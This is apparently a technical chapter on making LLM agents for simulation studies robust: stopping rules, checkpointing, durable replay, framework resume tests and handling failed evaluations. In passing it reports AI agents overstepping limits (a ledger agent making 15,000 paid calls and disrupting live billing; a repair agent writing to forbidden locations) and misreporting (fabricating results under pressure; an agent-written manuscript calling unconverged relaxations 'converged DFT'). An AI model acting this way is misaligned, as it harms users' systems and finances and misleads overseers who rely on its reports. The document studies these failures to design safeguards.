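Möller and colleagues' agent once stopped itself when four evaluations in a row failed because of a missing GPU. After the third failure, it set itself a stopping rule. It then paused the campaign cleanly, applied a patch and disclosed it.

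Stopping after four failures was reasonable based on the failure count alone, since three failed retries raised the probability of a persistent fault to 77% in the earlier retry example. If the error message identified the missing GPU, an orchestrator with a rule for that error could have stopped after the first failure. A circuit breaker's timed trials would not have been enough, because they would have kept failing until someone or something restored the GPU.

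The separate optimisation service makes such a pause easier because it stores each campaign's state and a record of its actions, so an interruption doesn't have to destroy earlier results. The disclosure matters because a patch may change how the program evaluates candidates, and results from before and after it may then not be comparable. But this is a single episode, and the agent invented the rule during the run. A limit set in the orchestrator beforehand would not depend on the model coming up with the rule again.

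A widely reported incident from accounting went very differently. The finer details are second-hand and come from a company blog post, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), which attributes them to *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), a report from Google Cloud's security business. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) also covers the Mandiant report and gives the same sum.

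In Churchill's account, a financial company used an agent to resolve anomalies in its ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called for that record failed. The agent then tried to force a correction and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000. It could write directly to the company's billing databases, and the loop disrupted live transactions even though no attacker was involved.

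The figures work out to more than four calls per second at roughly $3.30 each. A spending alert based on day-old billing data would have arrived long after the damage. If the calls cost about the same, a cap of 200 calls would have limited the bill to less than $700. Churchill recommends capping both total spending and the rate of calls, checking both caps before each paid call, and having a person take over when the agent reaches a cap. Handing a failure to a person or to a component with more authority is called escalation. A spending cap alone would not have protected the transactions, because even a few wrong writes can do harm. To protect them, the agent should have been able only to propose corrections.

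Both agents faced a fault that repetition could not fix. In a simulation campaign, slow evaluations leave more time to react, but the bill can grow just as large if the orchestrator starts many jobs in parallel.

### Stopping too early

Strict limits also stop runs that would have succeeded. In one task from Shen and colleagues, the model had to determine the number of chlorine atoms in a compound from its mass spectrum. A small Qwen model called the peak-extraction tool 11 times with different thresholds and found no peaks, then switched to another tool and got the right answer. On the same task, GLM-4.6V repeated the peak extraction with identical results for about 30 rounds, then sent calls without arguments until it reached the limit. An observer who counted only calls to the same tool could not have told the two runs apart after five rounds.

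The chance of recovery doesn't always fall as a run gets longer. Shen and colleagues measured how often a model acted correctly straight after a mistake. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 57% at steps 6–7, 9% at steps 8–9 and 63% at steps 10–12. A rule that stopped the agent at steps 8–9 would have prevented the later recoveries. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate fell from 29% to 10% and stayed low, so an early stop would have prevented far fewer recoveries. The rates for later steps include only runs that lasted that long, which may exaggerate Claude Sonnet 4's rebound.

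Step caps also have to fit the task. The experts' solutions to 79 of the benchmark's 259 tasks take at least eight steps, so a seven-step cap would stop any agent following one of them before it finished.

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when loops are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs get stuck in loops, and the detector catches 90% of them but also fires on 5% of the healthy runs. It then flags 45 looping runs and about 48 healthy ones. If each loop would waste 100 GPU-hours and each healthy run takes 20 GPU-hours to repeat, killing all flagged runs saves 4,500 GPU-hours and loses 960. If each loop would waste only 10 GPU-hours, killing them all saves 450 and still loses 960.

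A graded response reduces this loss. At the first alarm, the orchestrator can show the agent which calls it has repeated and suggest another tool. In tests by Shen and colleagues, switching tools or strategy worked more than twice as often as changing the arguments, though the models chose when to switch. If the alarm persists, the orchestrator can block the repeated call, and only after that stop the run and escalate. The hard spending cap applies throughout.

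How a run ends can affect whether the agent reports its result honestly. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents that made many retries seldom fabricated results, but demanding a final answer could change that. In one of their test settings, Shen and colleagues end each run with a prompt that asks for an approximate value if the model cannot compute one, which makes automatic scoring easier. In a real study, the same prompt would encourage the agent to invent a missing energy. The final form should instead accept "not obtained" as an answer and ask for the last error and the settings already tried.

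A stopped search can still produce a useful result. In a campaign by Möller and colleagues, the agent had to find a liquid formulation with a contact angle of 65° ± 1°. After correcting a measurement failure, it lowered the angle from 71.4° to 67.8°, which was still outside the target range. It concluded that the available reagents probably could not reach the target and recommended changing the formulation.

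## Saving state and resuming after a crash

Möller and colleagues' agent could pause its campaign cleanly because it chose when to stop. A crash can come at any time, such as halfway through writing a file or just after sending a job submission. To resume, the orchestrator needs a checkpoint, a saved state from which interrupted work can continue. It must also work out what happened between the checkpoint and the crash.

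### Three states that have to agree

A checkpoint can restore the simulation's files, which hold data such as atomic positions and electron density, and the agent's record of its plan, conversation and accepted results. It can't undo the effects the agent has already had on the outside world, such as jobs in the cluster's queue or orders for chemicals.

Suppose an orchestrator saves a checkpoint at noon. By 2 pm, the agent has found that its relaxed titanium dioxide surface is in the wrong magnetic state, corrected it, checked the new structure, and submitted job 4817, which adds the water molecule. Then the orchestrator's machine crashes. What goes wrong next depends on what the restart brings back:

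| Simulation files from | Agent's record from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 2 pm | The record lists the surface as checked, but the file contains the uncorrected structure. |
| 2 pm | Noon | The agent has no record of the correction and may overwrite the good structure. |
| Noon | Noon | Files and record match, but job 4817 is still running, and the agent submits a second one. |
| 2 pm | 2 pm | The agent can continue, provided the record includes job 4817. |

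The first case is the hardest to notice, because both the file and the record are genuine. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. A restart combines the restored state, any state the checkpoint didn't cover, and the current state of the outside world. Even if every file is intact, this combination may never have occurred in an uninterrupted run.

Saving the files and the record together prevents the first two errors. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this each time the model is about to make a decision. It restores the agent's context along with the files in its working directory, but it can't reverse network requests or calls to other services.

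To prevent the third error, the orchestrator needs a list of outside effects that a restart never rolls back. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, argue that the agent must not be able to change this list. They also prove that a complete list of calls and permissions isn't enough unless it links each call to the action the call refers to. Without these links, the orchestrator can't tell whether "submit the relaxation" in a restored plan means job 4817 or a new job.

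### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints take up computing time, while rare ones mean that a crash destroys more work. Young published a simple rule for balancing the two in 1974, and Daly refined it in 2006. Let C be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, M the mean time between failures, and T the computing time between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average and happens once per M, so the job loses a further share T/(2M):

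overhead = C/T + T/(2M)

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2CM)

With C = 2 minutes and M = 24 hours (1,440 minutes), T is √5,760, or about 76 minutes. The overhead is then 5.3%. The exact interval matters little, since halving or doubling it raises the overhead only to 6.6%.

The rule assumes that failures occur at random with a constant average rate, that M is much longer than both C and T, that the orchestrator detects each failure immediately, and that the last checkpoint is usable. M applies to the whole job. If each node fails once in 30 days on average, a job that needs 30 nodes has an M of one day.

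These assumptions don't always hold. A cluster's time limit isn't random, so the orchestrator can save shortly before it. If a persistent fault crashes the job at the same iteration every time, no choice of interval will help. Some codes can save only at certain points. For example, if a relaxation can save only between ionic steps and each step takes 20 minutes, saving after every fourth step comes close to the interval the rule gives.

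Some systems don't save the state of the simulation. DREAMS, by Wang and colleagues, saves the plan, the shared memory and the origin of each value together, so that a study can resume or go back to an earlier point. But it restarts each DFT calculation from scratch, because the files needed to continue it would take up too much disk space. When the convergence agent raises the limit from 200 to 300 iterations, the new run repeats the first 200.

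Whether this is reasonable depends on the length of the run. Under the same assumptions, a run that needs L hours of work and has no checkpoints takes M(e^(L/M) − 1) hours on average, including failed attempts. If M is 24 hours, a one-hour run takes about 61 minutes, so checkpoints would save almost no time. A ten-hour run takes 12.4 hours, and a two-day run takes more than six days.

### Half a file and endless restarts

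A damaged checkpoint can be worse than none. Fei and colleagues report how one caused the endless restarts on a busy GPU in their study of copper–zinc surfaces:

1. Something killed a DFT process while it was writing the history of its geometry optimiser. The file on disk ended partway through.
2. The saved density and wavefunctions were intact, so most of the checkpoint was still good.
3. On restart, the code tried to read beyond the end of the history file and exited immediately with an error.
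4. The scheduler started the job again with the same files, got the same error, and kept retrying indefinitely.
5. The number of completed ionic steps kept falling back to a low value, which a check of the GPU's load didn't reveal.

The fix was a partial restart, which discarded the optimiser's history, kept the saved density and built new starting wavefunctions from those of single atoms. This works because the optimiser uses the history only to calculate its next move. Its method, BFGS, estimates the curvature of the energy surface from earlier moves and can rebuild that estimate in a few steps. The relaxation still uses the same physical model and force target.

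It is unclear how much of the diagnosis came from the agent. The main text credits the system with tracing the loop to the corrupted history and presents the case as self-correction. But an appendix lists the fix among three local corrections by humans, and the detailed account of the case mentions a "one-time human diagnosis". The team then turned the fix into a standing rule and reports that the problem never came back. The case is therefore good evidence for the rule, but it does little to show that an agent can find such a fault alone.

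Two standard techniques would have prevented the loop. With an atomic write, a program writes a new file completely before it replaces the old one, so a crash leaves either the old version or the new one. With validation on load, the program checks each file before using it. A checkpoint with several files needs both, because a density from step 12 and a history from step 11 may each be intact but don't belong together:

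```
function save_checkpoint(step, parts):
    folder = new_empty_folder(step)
    for part in parts:
        write_and_flush(folder, part)
    write_and_flush(folder, sizes_and_checksums(parts))
    write_and_flush("latest.tmp", folder.name)
    rename("latest.tmp", "latest")

function load_checkpoint():
    for folder in checkpoints_from_latest_to_oldest():
        if every file in folder matches its size and checksum:
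            return folder
    return failure("NO_VALID_CHECKPOINT")
```

Flushing forces the data onto the disk before the program continues. A rename within one file system happens in a single step, so `latest` always names a complete folder. If the newest checkpoint is damaged anyway, the loader falls back to an older one. If none is valid, it returns an error that the scheduler shouldn't retry. The disk has to hold at least two checkpoints, which worsens the storage problem in DREAMS.

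A crash can also leave half a line at the end of the agent's own log. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes an agent that skips damaged lines in its log with a warning and loads the rest. That log only contains statistics on past tasks, so losing a line does little harm. In a log of submitted jobs, the damaged line could be the agent's only record of a job, so the orchestrator should compare the log with the scheduler's job list before it submits anything.

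### Replaying the log instead of asking the model again

Durable execution restores the agent's record without saving its process memory. The orchestrator logs each model output and tool result. After a crash, it reruns its own code from the beginning, using the logged results instead of calling the model or tools again. It makes new calls only after it reaches the end of the log.

Suppose the log of the water study contains these records when the machine crashes:

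| Record | Content | What the orchestrator does after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model output: relax the bare surface | Reads the decision from the log |
| 2 | About to submit a job with key A | Submits nothing, because record 3 contains the result |
| 3 | Result: converged, with an energy and a file path | Reads the result from the log |
| 4 | Model output: add a water molecule and relax again | Reads the decision from the log |
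| 5 | About to submit a job with key B | Finds no result and sends the request again with key B |

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends recording a call with outside effects before the tool runs, and recording each result before showing it to anyone. The system in *L3M* (2026) similarly stores its records before any action they authorise leaves the process. This order matters because if the orchestrator submitted the job and crashed before writing record 5, the log would contain no trace of the job. If it writes record 5 first and then crashes, the job's status is unknown, but the idempotency key makes it safe to send the request again.

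Asking the model again would not reliably reproduce its earlier decisions. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that rounding differences on the GPU can change a model's output even if it always picks the most likely next word. A fixed random seed doesn't guarantee the same output either, according to *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026). After a restart, the model might choose a different energy cutoff for the second half of a comparison.

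A new answer can also get past a check for duplicates. Zheng, Yang and colleagues let an agent based on Qwen3-32B make a transfer at a simulated bank, then restored it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. In all 10 trials, the agent wrote a new reference number, so the bank treated the second request as new and carried out the transfer twice. The bank made no duplicate transfers in 10 trials without a restore. Reusing the stored key, as in record 5, avoids this problem.

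*LogAct* (2026) argues that durable execution doesn't fit agents well. Engines such as Temporal and Restate are designed for programs whose possible steps the developer has defined in advance, along with a way to undo each one. An agent chooses its next step at run time, and many of its actions have no prepared undo. The run-time choices matter less for replay, because the orchestrator's loop can stay fixed while the log supplies the agent's choices. The lack of prepared undos is still a problem, because a log can keep a resumed run from ordering the same chemicals again but can't cancel the original order.

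Replay also depends on the orchestrator's code staying the same. If a developer changes the loop or a tool between the crash and the restart, the program may request a call that isn't in the log. Khatchadourian notes that a fixed list of recorded responses isn't enough when an agent makes different requests, and that such calls need an explicit rule. For recovery, the safe rule is for the program to stop and report the mismatch, because returning the next recorded result could assign the energy of one structure to another.

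### What agent frameworks restore

Most developers rely on their framework's checkpoints. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems and describe five in detail:

| System | What a checkpoint contains | When the system saves | What a restore does |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | After each round of steps | Runs all later steps again, including model and tool calls |
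| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory | By default, when a task ends | Continues without repeating finished tasks, according to its documentation |
| Hermes | Project files | Before it changes files or runs a command it recognises as destructive | Restores the files and removes the latest turn of the conversation |
| Cline | Project files, linked to a position in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Restores the files, the history or both, as the user chooses |
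| E2B | The files, memory and running processes of an isolated machine | When the developer's program requests it | Starts a new machine from the saved state |

LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's record but not the simulation's files. Hermes and Cline do save files, but Cline lets the user restore them without the history, so the history can show a surface as checked when the restored file is uncorrected. Hermes skips files above 10 MB, which would include many wavefunction files. E2B saves the most state, but its checkpoint doesn't include jobs on a separate cluster.

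None of these systems can undo changes made outside them, so repeated calls are a common problem. Zheng, Yang and colleagues collected reports of repeated or leftover effects from 12 agent frameworks and found that none of the frameworks ensured that each tool call takes effect exactly once. The reports come mostly from users and developers, so they show that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

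### The guarantees in "Resume Means Resume"

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) defines six guarantees that a framework should give when it resumes an interrupted run, and tests five frameworks against them. The tests use plain Python steps instead of a language model and count outside effects in a separate ledger, so the results don't depend on a model's behaviour.

| Guarantee | Meaning | Violation found |
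|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the last saved state. | CrewAI rebuilt its state from the initial values. |
| Effect exactly-once | No outside effect happens twice within a branch of the run. | LangGraph repeated a finished task after a crash. |
| Fork determinism | If a user returns to a saved question and answers it differently, the new branch follows the new answer. | LangGraph used the first answer again. |
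| Checkpoint validity | The framework rejects a state that breaks its own format rules. | LangGraph saved an invalid value without an error. |
| Consume-once | One approval can't trigger an action twice. | Two processes used the same LangGraph approval. |
| Recovery determinism | Identical logs lead to the same choice of steps to skip or repeat. | None |

A framework that never resumed a run after a crash would meet all six guarantees, so Khan also requires that a run eventually finish. For example, after a crash in the middle of a step, pydantic-graph repeated no effects, but only because it couldn't load the file it had written and so never resumed.

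Khan also proves that a framework can't always handle both repeated answers and new branches correctly unless the request shows which one the caller wants. A second copy of the same approval may be a network duplicate, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request for a second branch, which it should run. If the message is identical in both cases, no program can tell which case it is.

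The result for LangGraph matters most for long jobs. Khan killed a process after LangGraph had safely stored the result of a finished task, then resumed the run in a new process. The task ran again, although according to LangGraph's documentation successful steps don't rerun. Finished tasks did not run again after an ordinary pause for human approval, so a developer who tests only the pause would miss the problem. In DREAMS and any other system built on LangGraph, a step that submits a job should be safe to run twice.

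CrewAI's error was harder to see. In one test, CrewAI saved a checkpoint after the first method finished, and then the second method crashed. After the restore, the first method ran again and repeated its external side effect. CrewAI's state still looked correct because it had restarted from its initial values and counted the method only once. If the method had submitted a simulation, the duplicate job would have appeared only in the scheduler's list. CrewAI's documentation states that completed work won't run again, which this test contradicted, so a survey of documentation alone can't establish what a framework does.

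LlamaIndex Workflows behaved as documented. It has two patterns for human approval. The first repeats the part of a step that comes before the wait for approval, and the developers tell users to make that part safe to repeat. The other pattern passed every test Khan applied.

In Khan's tests, when two processes resumed the same LangGraph run simultaneously, the approved action happened twice in all 10 trials with each of two databases. The risk lasted about as long as the approved step, because LangGraph didn't mark the approval as used until the step ended. The tested steps lasted up to a few seconds, but if the same holds for longer ones, a step that waits for a ten-hour relaxation would leave its approval reusable for about ten hours. It is safer for the step to submit the job and end immediately.

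Khan's first repair checked for a second use of the approval when LangGraph saved it, which was too late because the action had already happened. A second version let only one process claim the approval when it loaded the checkpoint, and the action then happened once in every trial.

The durable-execution engine DBOS passed all of Khan's tests on the same kind of task, including a forced kill. It took three to five times as long as LangGraph's checkpoints to act on an approval and about half a second to start, but these delays hardly matter for jobs that run for hours. Khan's most detailed tests covered one July 2026 release of each framework, and LangGraph had fixed two earlier faults by then, so developers should repeat such tests on the version they use.

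### Rebuilding the model's context

After restoring the log, the orchestrator still has to decide what to include in the model's context. *L3M* computes the context from the log with a fixed function that leaves out steps the agent has taken back and replaces long passages with stored summaries. The same log therefore always produces the same context, and a crash can't destroy anything the model needs.

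In a long study, the full history won't fit into the context. Fei and colleagues' system made 13,679 tool calls over several weeks, so for each decision it selects the current goal and plan, relevant evidence, recent experiments, unresolved contradictions and earlier failures of similar actions. It refers to large files by name. DREAMS instead shortens the history each time a report passes its checks, replacing the steps behind the report with one summary and keeping the full steps in an archive.

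Fei and colleagues also keep the agent's interpretation, such as its current hypotheses, separate from the record of what happened. The system regularly rebuilds the interpretation from the stored evidence. This is meant to stop the agent from keeping a belief after the evidence for it is gone. But a model does the rebuilding, so two restarts from the same record can lead to different hypotheses and different next experiments.

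If the agent deliberately returns to an earlier checkpoint, the context should include what it learned after that checkpoint. Zhuang and colleagues add a short note on the abandoned attempt, for example on hypotheses it ruled out. With both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, agents that could go back in this way solved more of 82 software-engineering tasks than agents that carried on from their current state or agents that started over with notes from earlier attempts. However, going back is easier in these tasks than in a study with jobs on a cluster, because the work is almost entirely in files that the system can restore.

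After a crash, the context also has to include what is still uncertain. A useful message might be: "The orchestrator sent the job for the surface with water, but has no reply. The scheduler lists job 4817 under the same key, and it is still running." *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns against labelling a call without a result as "not run", because a tool's process can keep running after the program that started it has exited. It also warns that a crash marker can remain after a deliberate stop, in which case the next restart would continue work that the user had cancelled. The orchestrator should therefore log the user's decision to stop and check for it before resuming any job.

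## Limiting the damage to the rest of the study

Some steps fail permanently, despite retries, repairs and restores. The orchestrator can then hold back the steps that need the missing result and run the others. But even if those all succeed, the study can reach a wrong conclusion when the failures are concentrated in one kind of material.

### Blocking only the steps that need the result

A dependency graph lists every step of a study along with the steps whose results it needs. Here is one for a small study of water on titanium dioxide:

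| Step | Needs | If step 3 fails | If step 1 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relax the bare surface | Nothing | Unaffected | Failed |
| 2. Relax the water molecule | Nothing | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| 3. Relax the surface with water | 1 | Failed | Blocked |
| 4. Calculate the binding energy | 1, 2, 3 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 5. Calculate the vibrations of free water | 2 | Unaffected | Unaffected |
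| 6. Calculate the electronic structure of the bare surface | 1 | Unaffected | Blocked |

The orchestrator applies one rule whenever the status of a step changes:

```
for step in steps, each after the steps it needs:
    if step is waiting or blocked:
        if any needed step is failed or blocked:
            mark step as blocked
        else if every needed step is accepted:
            start step
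        else:
            mark step as waiting
```

A blocked step has used no computing time and none of its recovery budget. If a repair fixes step 3, the pipeline then calculates the binding energy automatically. A script that runs the steps in a fixed order would either stop at step 3 without running steps 5 and 6, or continue to step 4 and might read an old file.

The rule depends on what counts as accepted, which can differ between steps. A vibrational calculation needs a structure with almost no remaining forces, while a rough picture of the electronic structure may tolerate small ones. The graph can store the acceptance condition with each link. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had agents attempt four machine-learning research projects, three of which failed. In one project, the agents had no such condition and tested a hypothesis even though their baseline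 performed 95% below published results, which made any comparison with it meaningless. A minimum baseline score would have blocked the comparison.

Sometimes a check exposes a bad result only after later steps have used it. If the bare surface turns out to be in the wrong magnetic state, the orchestrator has to withdraw the results of steps 3, 4 and 6 as well, even if those steps finished normally. It can do this only if it recorded which version of each result every step used.

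Steps can also depend on each other without exchanging files. In their study of copper–zinc surfaces, Fei and colleagues use a separate model, the Auditor, to review the agent's work. The Auditor blocked a ranking of different crystal surfaces because the calculations had used different sampling meshes. Each calculation could run without the others' output, but the results could be ranked only if they all used the same mesh setting. If the graph treats shared settings as a separate step, a repair that changes the mesh for one surface automatically marks the others for recalculation.

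### Checks before submission

An analysis of job records from eight supercomputers, cited by Vegh and colleagues, found that a failed job often uses more resources than a successful one. Checking for errors before a job enters the queue is therefore worthwhile.

MatHarness, a system by Fei and colleagues, first turns a research proposal into a dependency graph with a specification for each job. It then checks the surface geometry, the availability of pseudopotentials and the consistency of the settings, and starts short trial runs. A trial run can reveal a missing file or an unsuitable GPU within minutes, but not a problem that appears only after hours. Fei and colleagues left testing each mechanism separately to future work, so we don't know how much the trial runs help.

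Trehan and Chopra found that agents facing a long task sometimes ran their code in "sample" or "test" mode instead of in full, which caused failures later in the pipeline. The orchestrator should mark the output of a trial run so that no later step can accept it.

LatticeMind, a system by Vegh and colleagues, checks whole chains of calculations. A typical chain first computes the electron density and then uses it to find how many electronic states exist at each energy. A model can write a valid input file for each stage and still fail to connect the second stage to the saved density. LatticeMind therefore has a model write a "workflow contract", which lists the required stages, the files that pass between them and the checks each stage must pass. Ordinary code then compares the generated files with the contract and with the DFT program's rules. If a check fails, the component that wrote the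 file receives the specific error and can correct the file. The workflow stops after three unsuccessful corrections.

The main benchmark has 44 cases for RESCU, a less widely used DFT code. Three mid-sized models, including GPT-5.4-mini, each obtained the reference values in all 44. Of the 132 runs, 119 passed the checks at the first attempt and 13 after one correction. On 23 of the harder cases, Vegh and colleagues added the components one at a time, with GPT-5.4-mini and three runs per case:

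| Version | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0% |
| With the code's documentation | 1.4% |
| With a workflow contract | 58.0% |
| With checks that reject faulty inputs | 79.7% |
| With correction before submission | 100% |

The version that repaired inputs only after a failed run solved 71% of cases. It attempted 14 repairs, of which five succeeded, and used about twice as many tokens per solved case as the full system. The full system still scored 87.0% when only the contract was removed, because the checks caught many of the same errors.

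The perfect score probably overstates how well the method would work on new problems. Vegh and colleagues adapted the cases from tutorials and documentation, which also supplied rules for the checks. Each model ran each of the 44 cases only once, so its true success rate could be as low as 92%. The method did transfer to VASP, where a model using it solved all 19 cases. Without the method, the same model wrote runnable inputs for seven cases and did not connect the saved density in any of the 13 chains that needed it.

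A language model writes the contract, so if it leaves out a stage, the comparison with the contract won't reveal the omission. The checks also can't establish that the settings are accurate enough or that the physical model is suitable. According to Vegh and colleagues, that still requires convergence tests and expert review.

### Limits on repairs and when to ask a person

An agent that repairs one step can damage others. On a shared GPU, it may kill a process that looks stuck but belongs to a different study. Killing its own processes is also risky. In the copper–zinc study, a process killed while writing a file left it truncated, which caused the endless restarts.

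Fei and colleagues forbid their agent to kill processes on shared GPUs. Elsewhere, it must match both the process ID and the working directory before killing a process. It may not overwrite or delete results without a backup, but it may clear large temporary files. The rules on killing processes came from a human correction during the study, and the team then added them to the agent's reusable instructions.

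However, an agent can ignore an instruction. Guo and colleagues' genomics repair agent tried to write to protected locations even though its rules forbade it. Restrictions that the operating system enforces are safer. LatticeMind runs generated analysis scripts in an environment that blocks network access, prevents them from starting other programs and limits where they can write. The orchestrator could let a repair agent write only in the directory of the current attempt, and cancel a job only if its identifier belongs to the study.

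Escalation makes sense when every remaining repair would change the scientific question, when an action could harm other people's work, or when the recovery budget runs out. It is also necessary when the agent lacks the evidence to identify the cause of the error. The dependency graph shows which steps can run while the agent waits for an answer. If step 3 of the water study needs a decision overnight, steps 5 and 6 can still run.

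In MatHarness, the research agent is told that no human is available and that it should use its best judgement. Events such as repeated failures, heavy computing use or an attempt to end the study trigger a review by the Auditor, which decides whether to escalate to a person. This keeps the agent from stopping for every small question, but a person hears of a problem only if the Auditor recognises it.

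People intervened 16 times in the copper–zinc study:

| Intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Setting the initial question | 1 |
| Correcting technical problems | 3 |
| Imposing a rule for excluding results | 1 |
| Changing the goal | 2 |
| Approving a decision | 9 |

Fei and colleagues report that none of the technical problems recurred after they wrote the corrections into reusable instructions. But this was a single study, and another material or cluster would probably bring new problems.

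### Failures are rarely random

When a step has failed for good, the simplest option is to leave the affected case out of the dataset. This is harmless only if the failures are unrelated to the quantity under study. In simulations they are often related, because difficult chemistry both makes convergence harder and changes the results. Vegh and colleagues cite a screen of new transition-metal complexes in which only 22% of 6,336 geometry relaxations succeeded.

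Suppose a study calculates the band gaps of 100 compounds. Eighty are non-magnetic, with an average gap of 3.0 eV, and 76 of these calculations succeed. The other 20 are magnetic, with an average of 1.0 eV, and only eight succeed. The true average is 2.6 eV, but the average of the 84 available values is

(76 × 3.0 + 8 × 1.0) / 84 = 2.81 eV

Weighting the two groups by their original sizes restores the correct average only if the failures within each group are unrelated to the gap. A more cautious method gives a range. If every missing gap lies between 0 and 5 eV, the average gap for all 100 lies between 2.36 and 3.16 eV.

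A missing value can also be a result. Vegh and colleagues used LatticeMind in a study of a light-absorbing alloy, with three atomic arrangements for each composition. At the highest indium content, two of the three had no clearly defined band gap, and the team didn't assign them one. They state that the gap values for this composition describe a single arrangement, and they compare all three with a measure that doesn't require a gap.

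### Failed evaluations in an optimiser

Failures can do more harm in a search than in a fixed dataset, because the results determine which calculations come next. In Bayesian optimisation, a statistical model predicts the scores of untested candidates from the scores of those already tested, and the optimiser uses these predictions to choose the next one to test. Möller and colleagues treated failures differently in two such campaigns.

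In the search through 1,512 molecules for a small energy gap, the campaign program rejected the five failed evaluations instead of recording them as observations. This was right for the four failures caused by the missing GPU, which had nothing to do with the molecules. The fifth evaluation failed because the large molecule hit the time limit, and rejecting it left the optimiser with no evidence that similar molecules might also take too long. The agent had already removed the largest molecules from the original table of 1,708, so the results apply only to the smaller ones.

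The cobalt campaign covered 144 ligands (molecules that attach to the metal), 36 for each of four linkers. Eight of 14 candidates received a penalty of 100 on every objective, while the best real score for one objective improved only from −0.083 to 0.192 over the campaign. If a statistical model rescales scores by their standard deviation, as many do, the penalties shrink this improvement to less than 0.01 standard deviations.

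Seven of the eight failures were relaxations that did not converge, and the eighth hit the time limit. Neither kind of failure is evidence that the ligands make poor catalysts. Yet eight of the optimiser's ten suggestions had the ethylene linker, the only one with any successful results. Two other linkers, which account for half of the ligands, had one failed evaluation each, and the optimiser never tried them again. Möller and colleagues consider the focus on ethylene a correct response to the data. It helped find calculations that would finish, but it left open whether the other linkers would make better catalysts. They didn't repeat the search without penalties, so it is unknown how much the penalties affected it.

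Their contact-angle campaign shows the effect of penalties more directly. The optimiser proposed a liquid with 60% ethanol, which the laboratory platform could not mix, and the program recorded an angle of 180°, the worst possible value. The next eight suggested liquids all contained less than 20% ethanol. After the team lowered the ethanol limit to 50% and removed the false value, the search moved to about 32% and found a better result. Then two measurements failed at 30–36% ethanol because a lamp had shifted and the image software couldn't find the edge of the droplet. The program again recorded 180°, even though these mixtures were close in composition to the best ones found so far.

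The agent didn't know about the lamp, but it later recognised that the program was treating missing measurements as bad ones. It proposed a new campaign with the 18 valid measurements. The program would repeat a failed measurement up to twice and, if it still failed, record no value. All five new measurements succeeded, so the new rule remained untested.

Penalties are easier to justify when the candidate itself is impossible. In a search for porous materials that separate xenon from krypton, 15 of the first 30 candidates combined parts that don't fit together, and each received a score of zero. The optimiser responded by choosing more buildable candidates, with 14 in the next 21 compared with one in the initial nine. However, all 15 buildable candidates had the same network type, one of seven. The follow-up search was limited to that type, and all 50 of its candidates were buildable. The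 agent never evaluated any of the buildable combinations from the other six types, which made up 360 of the original 420.

A real zero belongs in the data. When a flow-chemistry experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, the operator asked the agent to investigate. The agent examined the raw spectrum and found no peak where the product's peak would appear, so the zero was a valid observation.

The right treatment therefore depends on the cause of the failure:

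| Treatment | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Retry, then record no value | The failure has nothing to do with the candidate |
| Give a penalty score | Failure means that the candidate is bad |
| Remove the candidate from the search | A reliable rule shows that it is impossible |
| Keep the unfinished value with a larger uncertainty | Its error can be estimated |
| Model the chance of success separately | Failures follow a pattern, and the method stays the same |

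A separate model of feasibility predicts whether an evaluation will succeed, while the main model learns only from real scores. The optimiser can then rank candidates by

chance of success × expected improvement

Suppose candidate A has an expected improvement of 0.10 but only a 20% chance of success, while candidate B has an expected improvement of 0.03 and a 90% chance. Multiplying the two gives 0.020 for A and 0.027 for B, so the optimiser chooses B. If better starting structures raise A's chance to 60%, its product rises to 0.060 and the optimiser chooses A. With penalty scores, A would still look bad until someone removed those scores.

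In the cobalt campaign, a feasibility model would probably also have favoured ethylene, but the record would have shown that the other linkers were hard to calculate, not that they performed badly. The feasibility model must exclude failures with causes such as a missing GPU, and someone has to update it when the method changes. With only 14 evaluations, its predictions would be very uncertain.

### Best-effort results and the convergence gate

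Some calculations only partly succeed. In the copper–zinc study, MatHarness's convergence gate separated the 21 relaxations that met the force target from the 29 best-effort ones, and a person approved keeping the best-effort results. A companion program compares settings and convergence across the study and exits with a non-zero code if it finds a problem, so that the failure isn't silent.

Fei and colleagues wanted to know whether molecules on a copper surface drive zinc atoms below it. Each data point compares two relaxations, one with zinc at the surface and one with zinc deeper, so the 50 relaxations gave 25 points. The team excluded eight points because the two surfaces in each pair had rearranged into different structures. Of the remaining 17, 14 showed zinc moving below the surface.

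These 17 points rest on 34 relaxations, two per point. Because only 21 relaxations converged, at least 13 of the 34 were best-effort, and at least seven points include a best-effort result. Including one matters little for the largest shift, 0.40 eV, but it could change the sign of a shift close to zero.

The eight exclusions weren't random either, because the rule flagged shifts larger than 0.5 eV and so removed the strongest effects. Most of these were for oxygen-containing molecules packed densely on open surfaces. Zinc moved below the surface in 14 of the 17 remaining points, or 82%. Depending on the results for the eight excluded points, the share among all 25 could be anywhere from 56% to 88%.

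Fei and colleagues limit their main trends to the 17 points and disclose the best-effort results. The manuscript that MatHarness wrote explains the eight exclusions and reports those cases separately, but it calls the calculations "converged DFT" and doesn't mention the 29 best-effort relaxations. The phrase may refer to the sampling mesh, which had passed its convergence tests, but a reader would assume that the structures had converged too.

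### What the final report should disclose

A reader needs enough information to judge how the failures could have changed the conclusion. For the cobalt campaign, a short disclosure could look like this:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | Of 14 evaluations, 6 gave usable results, 7 relaxations did not converge and 1 hit the time limit |
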